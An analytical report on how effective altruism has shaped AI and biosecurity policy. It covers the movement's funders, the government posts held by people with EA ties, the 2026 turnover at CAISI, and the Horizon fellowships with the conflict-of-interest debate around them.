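# Effective altruism's influence on AI and biosecurity policy: the posts reached and the policies that followed

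## Effective altruism, existential risk and the meaning of a policy win

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how money and careers can do the most good. It first focused on charity for the world's poorest people. Since about 2014, some of its members have also tried to influence government policy, mainly on advanced artificial intelligence and pandemics from engineered pathogens. People with some tie to the movement have since taken government posts, advised ministers, paid for policy staff and campaigned for laws in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. Any estimate of what they achieved depends on who counts as part of the movement and what counts as a policy win.

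### From global poverty to human extinction

The movement's main philosophical source is a 1972 argument by the Australian philosopher Peter Singer. Most people agree that a passer-by should save a drowning child even if it ruins his clothes. If so, Singer argued, people should also give up comforts to save lives abroad, because distance makes no moral difference. According to an AFP report in The Standard in October 2026, the organised movement began in 2007, when Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left jobs in finance to found GiveWell. They set out to measure how much good a charity does, whereas earlier evaluators had looked at overheads and executives' pay. Two years later, the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord started Giving What We Can, which asks people to give at least a tenth of their income to relieve global poverty.

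The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) supports the movement but does not direct it. EA has no leader or spokesperson, according to Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), and joining takes little more than saying you belong. This makes it hard to count EA members in government.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Singer had argued that a stranger's distance does not matter, and some effective altruists concluded that it does not matter when the stranger is born either. This belongs to a family of views called longtermism, which give great weight to people who will live in the far future. The rationalists, an online community around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, had warned since the 2000s that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity, and they shared many members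 with effective altruism.

In 2014 the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that worked closely with CEA, published *Unprecedented Technological Risks*, a brief in which MacAskill, Ord and five other researchers put the case to officials. They cited the astronomer Carl Sagan's calculation that some 500 trillion people are yet to come if the population stays level and humanity lasts ten million years. They then explained why governments neglect such high stakes. Future generations have no vote. Safety from a global catastrophe is a public good, so each country has reason to leave the expense to others. Regulation puts its costs on a few firms, which lobby against it, and spreads its benefits thinly over everyone else.

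*Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies* (Beckstead and Ord, 2014) uses the length of human history to explain why technology is a greater concern than asteroids or volcanoes. Humans have existed for about 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. If the chance of natural extinction had been 1 in 500 per century, the chance of surviving this long would have been (1 − 1/500)^2,000, which is under 2%. The natural risk is therefore probably smaller than 1 in 500 per century. (Critics of this kind of reasoning point out that only a species that had survived could make the calculation.) Humanity has no comparable record of surviving engineered pathogens or machines more intelligent than people.

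The 2014 brief also contained an argument suited to finance ministries, which does not depend on any view about people not yet born. World output was about $70 trillion a year. With a discount rate of 3% and no growth, all future output has a present value of more than $2,000 trillion. Attendees at an Oxford conference in 2008 had estimated a more than 10% chance of a technological catastrophe over the century, or roughly 0.1% a year. If a catastrophe destroyed a tenth of that present value, the expected loss would exceed $200 billion a year.

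The weak figure is the 10%, which comes from a poll of people who had chosen to attend a conference on global risks. Even at 1%, though, the expected loss would be above $20 billion a year, far more than governments then spent on the problem. A more serious fault is that the calculation gives the value of eliminating the whole risk. No ministry can do that, and the brief included no estimate of how much a given policy would reduce the risk.

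Beckstead and Ord cited a 2012 survey of the 100 most-cited AI researchers in which the median respondent gave an 8% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome from human-level machines. They warned against taking the number at face value, since only 29 people had replied and none was an expert in forecasting. They also reported that a 2009 panel of about 20 leading researchers had doubted that people would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale. They concluded only that nobody could rule the danger out, so governments should study it and include it when they scan for future threats.

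Many members never changed cause. Zachary Robinson, the head of CEA, told AFP in 2026 that AI safety gets the most emphasis but global health and development has received much more money for years.

### The funders

Coefficient Giving, the largest of the movement's funders, was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It grew out of GiveWell and was still separating its brand from GiveWell's at the start of 2015. By then its staff had begun to consult computer scientists about AI. Its *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* includes notes of talks in February 2014 with Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon. The first commitments were small. Its *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016* reports one full-time appointment in biosecurity and one grant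 of $1.2 million on risks from advanced AI.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money that comes largely from Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. Sam Bankman-Fried, who said he had gone into finance to make a fortune he could give away, opened the FTX Future Fund in early 2022 with the proceeds of his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX. The fund closed when the exchange collapsed that November, and in 2024 a court sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for fraud. He had been the movement's best-known figure, and its growth stopped for several years.

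Sebastian Farquhar, who ran CEA in 2015, said his figures for the EA community's funding were loose because it was "so hard to define what counts as EA money". He put the community's yearly giving at that time on the order of $50 million, including $15 million for existential risk research from the Leverhulme Foundation, a general funder of research. He also estimated that CEA's own policy project got around 40% of its funds from outside the community.

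### Who counts as an effective altruist

The same difficulty applies to people. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, says he is not part of the movement. He once shared a home with Karnofsky, who is now married to Amodei's sister and works at Anthropic. Friendship and marriage are poor evidence of what a person will do in office, though some critics would count him as an effective altruist because of them. It is easier to check whether a person identifies with EA, has worked in its organisations, has taken money from its donors, or only supports the same policies.

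Helen Marsh, an invented official, is the deputy head of a government office that tests AI models. She entered government on a one-year fellowship funded by Coefficient Giving. Before that, she worked at a think tank that gets about half its budget from EA donors and describes itself as independent. She has never called herself an effective altruist, and she wants the law to require tests of advanced models before release.

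| Definition of an effective altruist | Does Marsh count? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Identifies with the movement | No | She declines the label when a newspaper asks |
| Has worked in its organisations | Arguable | Her old employer is half-funded by EA donors and rejects the description |
| Has taken money from its donors | Yes | Coefficient Giving paid for her fellowship |
| Supports the same policy | Yes | She favours compulsory testing, and so do most of her colleagues |

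Counting only self-declared members would find no effective altruists in her office, while counting everyone who supports the policy would find a majority. A count by identity is too low when people have reason to avoid the label, as they have since the fraud at FTX and the political attacks of 2026. A count by funding includes people whom donors chose because of views they already held. A count by shared policy is the least reliable, because it would include a general who wants AI models tested for military reasons.

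Real careers are also hard to classify. Jason Matheny ran IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, when he spoke at the movement's San Francisco conference in 2016. The notice of his talk, EA Global's *Jason Matheny* (2016), lists his earlier job at the Future of Humanity Institute, where he worked on existential risk. That job connects him to the movement but doesn't show whether he called himself an effective altruist. The Center for Global Development's *The UK as an Effective Altruist* called Dominic Cummings a "champion" of effective altruism when he was the British prime minister's most influential adviser. The think tank's analysts meant that he liked evidence and careful reasoning about how to do the most good with a given budget. They didn't mention any job at an EA organisation or any grant.

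The number of posts that effective altruists have reached has four possible values, depending on the definition. A wider definition gives a larger number, but one that is less informative about the movement's own effect.

### Six stages of success

*Policy*, the EA Forum's own guide to the subject, describes two routes to influence. Organisations can advise policymakers from outside, or members of the movement can become policymakers. Either route can stop well before it makes the world safer. This section therefore separates six stages and gives, for each of the first five, an example of a policy that got no further. No policy is known to have reached the sixth.

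1. Access: people in power give the advocates a hearing. In 2014 British policymakers heard a proposal for more disaster shelters and, as Niel Bowerman, a co-founder of CEA, recalled, found it "too weird".
2. Post: someone with a tie to the movement holds a job with influence over the matter. Matheny was a senior White House technology official in 2021 when the White House published a $65 billion plan for pandemic defences, and Congress never voted the money.
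3. Adoption: a body with the authority to do so approves the policy. California's legislature passed SB 1047, a safety bill for the largest AI models, in August 2024, and the governor vetoed it a month later.
4. Legal force: the policy binds somebody. President Biden's order of October 2023 required companies to report their largest AI training runs, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025, before officials had finished the rule for regular reports.
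5. Implementation: officials carry the policy out and the people it covers comply. Britain greatly increased its spending on research aid in the years to 2019, when a review, the Center for Global Development's *UK Research Aid* (2019), came out under the subtitle "Tied, Opaque, and Off-Topic?".
6. Lower risk: the chance of a catastrophe falls. No policy on AI or engineered pandemics has a measured effect of this kind, because the catastrophes in question have never happened and so have no past rate to compare with.

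The order of the stages is rough. Outsiders can get a policy adopted without an ally in post, and companies sometimes keep a promise that no law enforces. But reaching an early stage does not show that a later one was reached. A meeting with a minister is evidence only of access, and a statute can have legal force even if nobody obeys it.

### The British talks of 2014 and 2015

CEA attempted policy work early, and Bowerman wrote an unusually frank account of it. In the year to September 2014, he, Ord, MacAskill and four colleagues generated hundreds of policy options and held over a dozen meetings with party advisers, politicians and civil servants. They were drawn to policy because the government of a developed country typically controls a budget on the order of a trillion dollars a year, so a small shift in it could outweigh a great deal of private giving.

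Policymakers set aside the vast majority of the proposals without further study. They turned down research on forecasting and global catastrophes because it would cost the government money, and a tax on non-free-range meat because it would cost voters money. They also turned down more immigration because it was too unpopular, and larger crates for pigs because farming interests could block them.

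One of the two ideas that got a closer look was an international panel on biotechnological risk, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate science for governments. Steve Stedman, a former UN official, had already explored the idea with more than fifty experts. He found no senior scientist willing to champion it and returned his remaining funding. Bowerman saw two reasons for the failure. The IPCC had a consensus to report, whereas biologists still disagreed about whether some dangerous experiments should go ahead. Biologists who raised the alarm would also invite restrictions on their own laboratories, while climate scientists who did so could expect more research money.

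The other idea was for a parliamentary science committee to hold an inquiry, and the government would have to reply to it in writing. Such committees mostly summarise what witnesses tell them, and in 2014 the witnesses would have had little to offer. Researchers disagreed about what to do even inside the Future of Humanity Institute. Bowerman judged both ideas premature.

He had thought he would need to persuade officials that the problem existed. They accepted it more readily than he had expected and moved on to specific responses, "which is where I felt we had the least to say". Even after agreeing, the officials did not work on responses themselves but assumed that their visitors would.

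The gains were in attention. Bowerman reported that politicians and civil servants in several departments read the 2014 brief, a claim that rests on his word. The public record also shows that Beckstead and Ord were invited to write a chapter for the Government Chief Scientific Adviser's annual report, though the volume carries a notice that its contents are not the policy of any government. On the six-stage scale, these gains count only as access. Bowerman had good reason to claim more, which makes his account of the failures easier to believe.

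The work continued under the Global Priorities Project, a joint venture of CEA and the Future of Humanity Institute. Farquhar and Cotton-Barratt took public questions in early 2015 in *We are Seb Farquhar and Owen Cotton-Barratt from the Global Priorities Project*. They said the project had two full-time staff and had paused its approaches to officials until after the general election in May. Its main targets were the Cabinet Office and the Treasury, along with the health and aid departments where interests overlapped. They thought 5 to 15 years was a more realistic timescale for results than 1 to 3.

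The project seemed to get a result within the year. In late 2015 the aid department announced £2.5 billion over five years for pandemic prevention and for research on malaria, tuberculosis and other neglected diseases, a shift that the project had recommended. Farquhar estimated that the change was worth the equivalent of $1.5 billion to $30 billion in donations to a leading malaria charity, so even a very small share of the credit would repay the project's budget many times over. The size of that share is uncertain. When other members of the movement pressed him, he guessed that between 5 and 50 groups with some causal connection to the decision had made recommendations on the balance between research and direct aid. He asked officials privately how much the project's advice had mattered, but they usually preferred that he not repeat their answers, so outsiders cannot check such claims.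 The government adopted the policy and spent more on research, but the movement's contribution could have been anything from nothing to a little.

The longer-term work has left a clearer record. Farquhar, Halstead and colleagues (2017), in *Existential Risk*, called on the international community to build its capacity to deal with such risks. Some years later a parliamentary committee took evidence on extreme risks, and Ord made a more specific proposal in *Written evidence (RSK0033)*. He proposed eight government units, each responsible for one class of danger, including one for AI and one for biological security.

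### What each kind of evidence can answer

Farquhar's private conversations with officials are weak evidence. Better kinds exist, but each is useful for a different question. Appointment records and published careers show who held a post, when, and where they had worked before, but not what they did in the post. Grant databases and lists of fellows show who paid for whom, which establishes affiliation only when it is defined by funding.

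Researchers can trace influence on a rule's content through its drafting history, which includes successive texts, amendments, consultation replies and lobbying registers. If a clause first appears in an advocate's paper and then, in similar words, in a bill, the advocate has at least a claim to it. Compliance checks can show whether companies and laboratories later changed what they do. Election spending and votes can show whether backing a policy hurt a politician electorally. Opponents' reactions are evidence of how powerful they believe the movement is, but they may be wrong.

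This material alone does not settle what would have happened without the movement. To answer that, researchers need process tracing, which tests a causal claim against the documents and events it predicts, and explicit estimates of how events would otherwise have gone.

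## Appointment records: who has held which government post

At least nine people with a documented tie to effective altruism have held a senior post in AI or biosecurity policy, or advised the officials who did. Nearly all of them had advisory or coordinating roles. The people who could sign an order, lift an export control or approve a code of practice had no known tie to the movement.

### The posts and the ties

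The evidence for the ties below comes from official biographies, employers' staff pages and people's own statements. A grant to someone's employer counts only as a funding tie. Geoffrey Irving has no documented tie, but the list includes him for comparison because he does the same kind of work as colleagues who have one.

| Name | Post | Dates | Formal powers | Tie to EA | Source for the tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
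| Jason Matheny | Director of IARPA | 2015–2018 | Chose which intelligence research to fund | Worked at the Future of Humanity Institute | Notice of his 2016 EA Global talk |
| Jason Matheny | Deputy assistant to the president for technology and national security | 2021–2022 | Coordinated agencies and advised | As above; also founded a think tank with Open Philanthropy's money | The think tank's founding announcement |
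| Tarun Chhabra | Senior director, later coordinator, for technology on the National Security Council (NSC) staff | 2021–January 2025 | Coordinated agencies and prepared choices for the president | Worked at Matheny's think tank | Official biography |
| Ben Buchanan | White House special adviser on AI | 2023–January 2025 | Advised and coordinated | Worked at Matheny's think tank | Official biography |
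| Paul Christiano | Head of AI safety, US AI Safety Institute | From April 2024 | Designed tests; could not block a model's release | Advised Open Philanthropy, which also funded his research centre | Open Philanthropy's and the centre's own pages |
| Beth Cameron | NSC senior director for global health security and biodefence | 2021–2022 | Coordinated agencies and advised | Worked on a biosecurity programme that Open Philanthropy helped to fund | Employer's biography and grant listing |
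| Tom Inglesby | Senior adviser on the response to COVID-19 | 2021–2022 | Advised | Directs a Johns Hopkins centre that Open Philanthropy funds | The centre's staff and funding pages |
| Jade Leung | Chief technology officer, UK AI Security Institute; also the prime minister's AI adviser since 2025 | From 2023 | Directs technical work; advises the prime minister | Worked at the Future of Humanity Institute | Published career |
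| Geoffrey Irving | Research director, later chief scientist, UK AI Security Institute | From 2024 | Directs research | None documented | Published career |
| Toby Ord | Outside adviser to the Prime Minister's Office, the Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science | Occasional | Advice only | Identifies with EA; co-founded Giving What We Can | His own statements |
| Markus Anderljung | Vice-chair of a working group on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI | September 2024–July 2025 | Helped draft; others approved the text | Ran Effective Altruism Sweden | Employer's biography |

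Ord and Anderljung have the clearest ties to effective altruism. Ord helped start the movement, and Anderljung led one of its national organisations before he joined the Centre for the Governance of AI, a think tank that Leung helped found and that began inside the Future of Humanity Institute. Matheny's tie is nearly as strong. He worked at the same institute and published a paper in 2007 on the cost-effectiveness of preventing human extinction.

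The cases of Chhabra and Buchanan are weaker. Like Matheny, both joined the Biden White House from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which Matheny founded at Georgetown University in 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy. CSET may have been a route into government, but Chhabra had already served on President Obama's NSC staff, and Buchanan had made his name with books about cyber conflict. A Democratic president looking for specialists in technology and national security could have found either man without CSET.

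Cameron's career is an even better reason not to read too much into a grant. She ran the NSC's work on global health security at the end of the Obama administration, then joined the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a charity whose biosecurity programme Open Philanthropy later supported. She returned to much the same government job in 2021. Inglesby was working on epidemics and bioterrorism at Johns Hopkins long before Open Philanthropy existed. Both were already established experts when Open Philanthropy backed them, and their government appointments came afterwards.

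Irving joined the British institute from Google DeepMind and had earlier worked at OpenAI. In 2018 he and Christiano co-wrote a paper on training AI systems by having them debate each other. Sharing a research interest with someone who has EA ties is only a weak tie, so he counts only under the loosest definition, support for the same policies.

### Deciding and advising

A post has decision-making power when its holder can issue a binding rule, commit public money, impose or lift a restriction, or appoint the people who run an agency. An adviser can draft the rule or argue for the money, but someone else has to agree. Of the posts in the table, Matheny's at IARPA comes closest to having this power, because the director chooses which research programmes to fund. Leung and Irving also make decisions about what their institute tests and studies, but neither can forbid a company to release a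 model.

The export controls of June 2026 illustrate the difference. The Commerce Department cut off access to the AI company Anthropic's most advanced models, citing national security. Chris Fall then led the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute. Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?*, citing Politico, reports that he was behind the talks with senior Anthropic executives about restoring access. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* reports that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, lifted the restrictions after nearly three weeks. Fall's advice may have shaped the outcome, but he could not have ended the ban himself.

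Formal powers are also a poor guide to who gets consulted. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as a central figure in AI decisions that June, although he does not directly oversee AI testing. He was Amazon's point of contact for its safety concerns about Anthropic. CAISI, which tests models, had no part in Gold Eagle, a White House programme launched in July to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities across federal agencies, though NDTV lists its parent, the Commerce Department, among the participants.

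People without a known tie to the movement held these comparable posts:

| Name | Post | Dates | Decides or advises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gina Raimondo | US commerce secretary | 2021–2025 | Decided; chose the leaders of the US AI Safety Institute |
| Howard Lutnick | US commerce secretary | From 2025 | Decides; controls exports and CAISI's parent department |
| Peter Kyle | UK technology secretary | 2024–2025 | Decided; was responsible for the UK institute |
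| Henna Virkkunen | European Commission vice-president for technology | From 2024 | Decides, with the other commissioners |
| Bruce Reed | White House deputy chief of staff | 2021–2025 | Advised; oversaw AI policy for President Biden |
| Elizabeth Kelly | Director, US AI Safety Institute | 2024–2025 | Ran the institute; could not block a release |
| David Sacks | White House AI and crypto adviser | 2025–March 2026 | Advised |
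| Sriram Krishnan | White House senior policy adviser on AI | 2025–June 2026 | Advised |
| Paul Friedrichs | Director, White House pandemic preparedness office | 2023–January 2025 | Coordinated agencies and advised |
| Gerald Parker | Head of biosecurity and pandemic response, NSC staff | 2025 | Coordinated agencies and advised |
| Ian Hogarth | Chair, UK AI taskforce and then institute | From 2023 | Led strategy and recruitment; no power over companies |
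| Matt Clifford | UK prime minister's adviser on AI opportunities | 2025 | Advised |

"No known tie" means that these people's published career histories list no job at an EA organisation. It doesn't rule out a private donation or a friendship.

The split between the two tables reflects who usually gets cabinet posts. In every field, these posts go to politicians and their allies, and seldom to specialists. The people with EA ties were mostly specialists, so they reached the jobs that specialists usually reach. This limits how much influence anyone can attribute to them. Biden signed an order that Buchanan had worked on, but it also needed the support of Reed, Raimondo and Biden himself.

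### After January 2025

Chhabra and Buchanan left the White House with Biden. A new president of the other party replaces nearly all such staff, so their departure is not evidence of hostility to effective altruism. The second Trump administration went further than usual. Fortune (2025) reported that within days Mike Waltz, then the national security adviser, sent about 160 nonpolitical NSC staff, including experts on counterterrorism and climate, back to their home agencies to make sure that those who remained were committed to the president's agenda. A nonpolitical staff member with an EA tie would probably have been sent back too, whatever their views on AI.

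Chhabra joined Anthropic as its head of national security policy. Buchanan went to Johns Hopkins University, and press reports have also named him as an outside adviser to Anthropic. Kelly left the US AI Safety Institute in February 2025 and also joined Anthropic. She had come from the National Economic Council and has no known EA tie, though critics of the company have treated these moves as proof of a single network. Companies regularly hire officials who know how Washington works, but three moves to one company suggest that Anthropic wanted people from the Biden team, and perhaps that the officials liked its approach to safety.

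Matheny had already left in 2022 to run RAND, the research organisation that advises the US government, and Cameron and Inglesby left their posts the same year. It is less clear how long Christiano stayed at the institute.

The British appointments lasted better. Leung and Irving kept their jobs when Labour replaced the Conservatives in July 2024, probably because both had technical roles in an agency that the two main parties supported. Keir Starmer chose Leung as his AI adviser in 2025 after Clifford stepped down, and she kept her post at the institute. Anderljung's role in Brussels ended when the experts finished the code of practice in July 2025, and he remained at his think tank.

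Short tenures were also common among Trump's own choices. Parker resigned as head of biosecurity after about six months. Sacks gave up his role in March 2026, and Financial Express noted that nobody had replaced him four months later. NTD's *Former Musk Adviser Sriram Krishnan Leaving White House AI Role* (2026) reported that Krishnan, a former Twitter executive who had advised Elon Musk on buying the company, would leave at the end of June. So the movement's unpopularity is not needed to explain the turnover in these jobs.

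In October 2026 Trump gave much of this work to a new body, the Super Intelligence Force. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reported that its leaders were Jay Clayton, Andrew Ferguson, Emil Michael and Scott Kupor, and that it had no statutory authority. Any binding power its leaders have must therefore come from their other offices. Clayton, the director of national intelligence, also took temporary charge of the White House cyber office in November while the nominee, Kirsten Davies, awaited Senate confirmation, according to *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* (DiMolfetta, 2026). None of the four has a documented job at an EA organisation.

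### Three heads of CAISI in four months

A link to Anthropic probably did decide one appointment in this period. CAISI appears to have had no permanent director for more than a year after Kelly left. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, but within days it chose Fall instead.

Accounts of what happened to Burns differ. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that he was still onboarding when the department picked someone else. NDTV says that he had taken office and left less than a week later. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites the Washington Post's account, in which officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised that he had worked for Anthropic. The department thanked him for his willingness to serve and said only that it had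 decided to move in a different direction.

The Post's explanation fits the circumstances. Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a "supply chain risk". If the department had simply preferred Fall's scientific record, it could have compared the two men before it offered Burns the job. A late discovery at the White House better explains why the reversal came so late. But it is odd that anyone could have missed the last employer of a well-known researcher, and the department has never confirmed the account. The government was also not avoiding Anthropic altogether, as Mitchell noted a report that the National Security Agency was using the company's Mythos Preview model.

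These accounts don't establish whether effective altruism played a part. They cite Burns's employer, not his beliefs, donations or friends, and nobody seems to have objected to his time at OpenAI. The simplest explanation is that he lost the post because his last employer, Anthropic, was in a dispute with the administration. Some officials may regard Anthropic and effective altruism as the same thing, but there is no direct evidence that they did in this case.

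An earlier dispute was explicitly about effective altruism. In March 2024 VentureBeat reported, citing anonymous sources, that some staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the parent of the US AI Safety Institute, had threatened to resign if Christiano joined because they feared his links to effective altruism would compromise the institute's objectivity. Raimondo appointed him the next month anyway. Two years later, by contrast, a job at Anthropic was probably enough to end an appointment.

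Fall's career was unlikely to provoke a political fight. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that he worked at the Office of Naval Research, the White House science office and the Energy Department, where he ran the Office of Science in Trump's first term. He then spent three years at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the government. He resigned as CAISI director in July 2026, after three months.

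The department gave no reason for Fall's resignation, though one official said everyone had understood from the start that the appointment was interim. In April, however, the department had announced Fall as "the next Director" and praised his scientific leadership. The statement that Mitchell printed does not mention an interim term, so the official's explanation is open to some doubt. Fall had dealt with Anthropic during the June ban, but no published account links this to his resignation.

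Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became the centre's acting head. He had been dean of engineering at Purdue University, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*, and his published career history includes no EA organisation or AI company. In July he was reportedly assessing candidates for the permanent post. The centre still had no permanent head in November, by which time it had been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

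By then the job may have changed so that a future director would have less say over the centre's work than Kelly had. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. The news agency's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that critics feared politicians could alter or bury the centre's findings, while others thought being closer to the president might bring it money and attention.

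### What a list of posts leaves out

A table of appointments can show that Buchanan was in the White House when Biden's officials wrote an order on AI, but not which paragraphs he wrote or opposed, or whether Reed overruled him. Similarly, CAISI had stopped publishing its safety reports by August 2026, with Raman as acting head, but his appointment alone does not show that he made that decision.

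It is harder still to know what another appointee would have done. The same department chose Burns and Fall for the same post in the same month, and only one had worked at Anthropic. But their records can't be compared, because Burns was removed before he had time to do anything. Burns's removal shows what the administration objected to, but not what he would have changed.

Other cases suggest that a replacement would often have favoured similar policies. Hogarth, a technology investor, published an essay in 2023 calling for a slower race towards "God-like AI", and weeks later the British government put him in charge of its AI taskforce. He had reached that view without working at an EA organisation. Kelly, who ran the American institute that employed Christiano, also supported testing advanced models. Ministers choose advisers partly because they already agree with them, so if Christiano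 had declined, Raimondo would presumably have looked for someone else who took the risks seriously.

But she might have struggled to find someone as qualified as Christiano. He had helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training AI systems on people's judgements of their answers, and few researchers had spent as long studying how such systems might deceive their developers. An appointee's personal effect is likely to be larger in a technical post like this, with few qualified candidates, than in a general White House job that dozens of qualified people could fill.

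In 2023 few people outside the AI companies had studied the dangers of advanced models full time, and many of those who had were working at places that EA donors funded. If Leung had turned down the British post, the next candidate might well have had a similar background. That would make Leung's own contribution look small without diminishing the movement's, because its donors had helped pay for the field from which governments were hiring.

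Finally, a list that starts from people with suspected ties will always make the movement look large. The NSC alone had at least 160 nonpolitical staff on loan from other agencies in January 2025, and only three of the people with EA ties above (Matheny, Chhabra and Cameron) had served in its senior jobs under Biden. A fair measure of the movement's share would count every comparable post, whoever held it. It would also include junior staff, among them the fellows whose salaries EA donors paid, because junior staff often write the first draft of a policy but are rarely named in announcements.

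## Grants and fellowships: the money behind policy staff and think tanks

Since 2022, effective altruism's largest funder has helped pay the salaries of dozens of people working in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. It has also given much larger sums to the think tanks themselves. The payments are fairly easy to trace, but there is much less evidence of what the recipients changed in policy.

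### How a Horizon fellowship works

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a Washington non-profit, runs a fellowship that places specialists in AI and biotechnology in policy jobs. Its founders started the fellowship in 2022 as consultants to Open Philanthropy and later set up the institute.

Applicants to the Horizon fellowship answer written questions, sit interviews, give references and do a short paid work test, according to the 2027 call in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). Horizon looks for knowledge of a technology and does not require policy experience. People also reach the fellowship through Horizon's events. Harvard's *AI Innovation Security Policy Workshop* (2026) advertised a workshop that Horizon ran with the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank. Many past participants had gone on to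 the fellowship or to the foundation's own programme for conservatives.

From January to March, the new fellows train part-time online in how the federal government works and how to write a policy memo, finishing with a weekend in Washington. In April and May they look for a host. Fellows choose which offices to approach, which fits Horizon's statement that it does not direct them to particular ones. Horizon does make introductions, which presumably affect where fellows end up, and it also comments on applications and prepares fellows for interviews. Nearly all find a place, and most get several offers.

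Horizon then pays the fellow, and the host directs the work. For 2027, ordinary fellows get a base salary of $130,000 and senior fellows at least $190,000, for a 12-month term that may be renewable. Junior fellows serve for six months at an annual rate of $78,000 and can work only at think tanks. In July 2026 Horizon also advertised a faster scheme for experienced people who could start in executive branch offices as soon as possible. *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)* (Ogar, 2026) lists salaries from $170,000, and from $250,000 for senior fellows.

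The ethics rules depend on the branch of government. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows a non-profit to lend someone to a federal agency and keep paying the salary. People on such loans must obey the main federal conflict-of-interest laws, which bar them from matters in which they or their outside employer have a financial stake. In Congress, the House ethics manual tells offices not to give fellows duties that benefit their sponsor, except through what the fellow learns. The Senate requires full-time fellows who stay longer than 90 days to accept its code of conduct. It is less clear how these rules apply to a donor who funds the sponsor.

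In January 2026, the Horizon Institute for Public Service said in a job advertisement, *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)* (2026), that it had placed more than 80 fellows since 2022 and expected to place 35 more that year, its largest cohort. That would bring the total to at least 115 by the end of 2026.

Horizon's cohorts are now larger than those of TechCongress, an older non-profit that pays technologists to work in Congress. Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026) counts 16 TechCongress fellows in the class of 2026, although TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* lists 15. But Horizon is still the smaller programme in Congress, where TechCongress has placed 140 people. Many Horizon fellows go to agencies and think tanks instead.

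### The investigation of 2023

Few people outside Washington had heard of Horizon before October 2023, when Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. The article reported that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows and had set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for Horizon's first cohort.

The placements put fellows in good positions to influence AI law. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied on Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young for AI legislation, and each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing to require a licence for companies building advanced AI, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Other current and former fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, on the House Science and Senate Commerce committees, and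 at RAND and CSET.

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called this a conflict of interest. He argued that congressional fellows should not work on issues where their funder has a policy interest, or draft laws that might benefit their backers. In his view, the AI industry was putting its own staff into Congress to write the rules.

The financial part of this charge had some basis. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, Moskovitz had joined a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021, and Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the funder's grants on AI policy, sat on Anthropic's board. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, replied that the OpenAI money was a grant and bought no shares, and that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. Moskovitz said he would put any profit from Anthropic back into philanthropy.

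It was unclear which rules the companies wanted. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that licensing would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from smaller rivals. Levine answered that rules for the most advanced models would burden those two companies most. Sam Altman of OpenAI had asked Congress for licences, but Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had publicly opposed them that June. A fellow who helped Blumenthal with licensing would therefore have been advancing a policy that one company supported and the other opposed. Stretton's description of an industry inserting its staff went beyond the evidence, since the salaries came from a philanthropic funder and Politico identified only one fellow who had come directly from an AI company.

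The complaint about policy interests is stronger, because Open Philanthropy wanted Congress to act on catastrophic risks and was paying for staff in the offices that were writing AI bills. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, said the programme had no policy goals, did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risk and included fellows who disagreed about it. Levine added that Open Philanthropy had played no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows. However, according to an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 found by Politico, the fellowship would consider people who shared the funder's interest in catastrophic risks. According to the same document, ideological diversity was welcome and no particular worldview was required, so it is evidence of an initial preference, not a requirement for every applicant.

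Zwetsloot did not answer when Politico asked how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. David Skaggs, a former board chairman of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where fellows came from. That seems a reasonable minimum, and it does not require anyone to prove a bad motive. Horizon already published its fellows' biographies and placements, which Politico used, but outsiders could not see how much it still depended on one donor.

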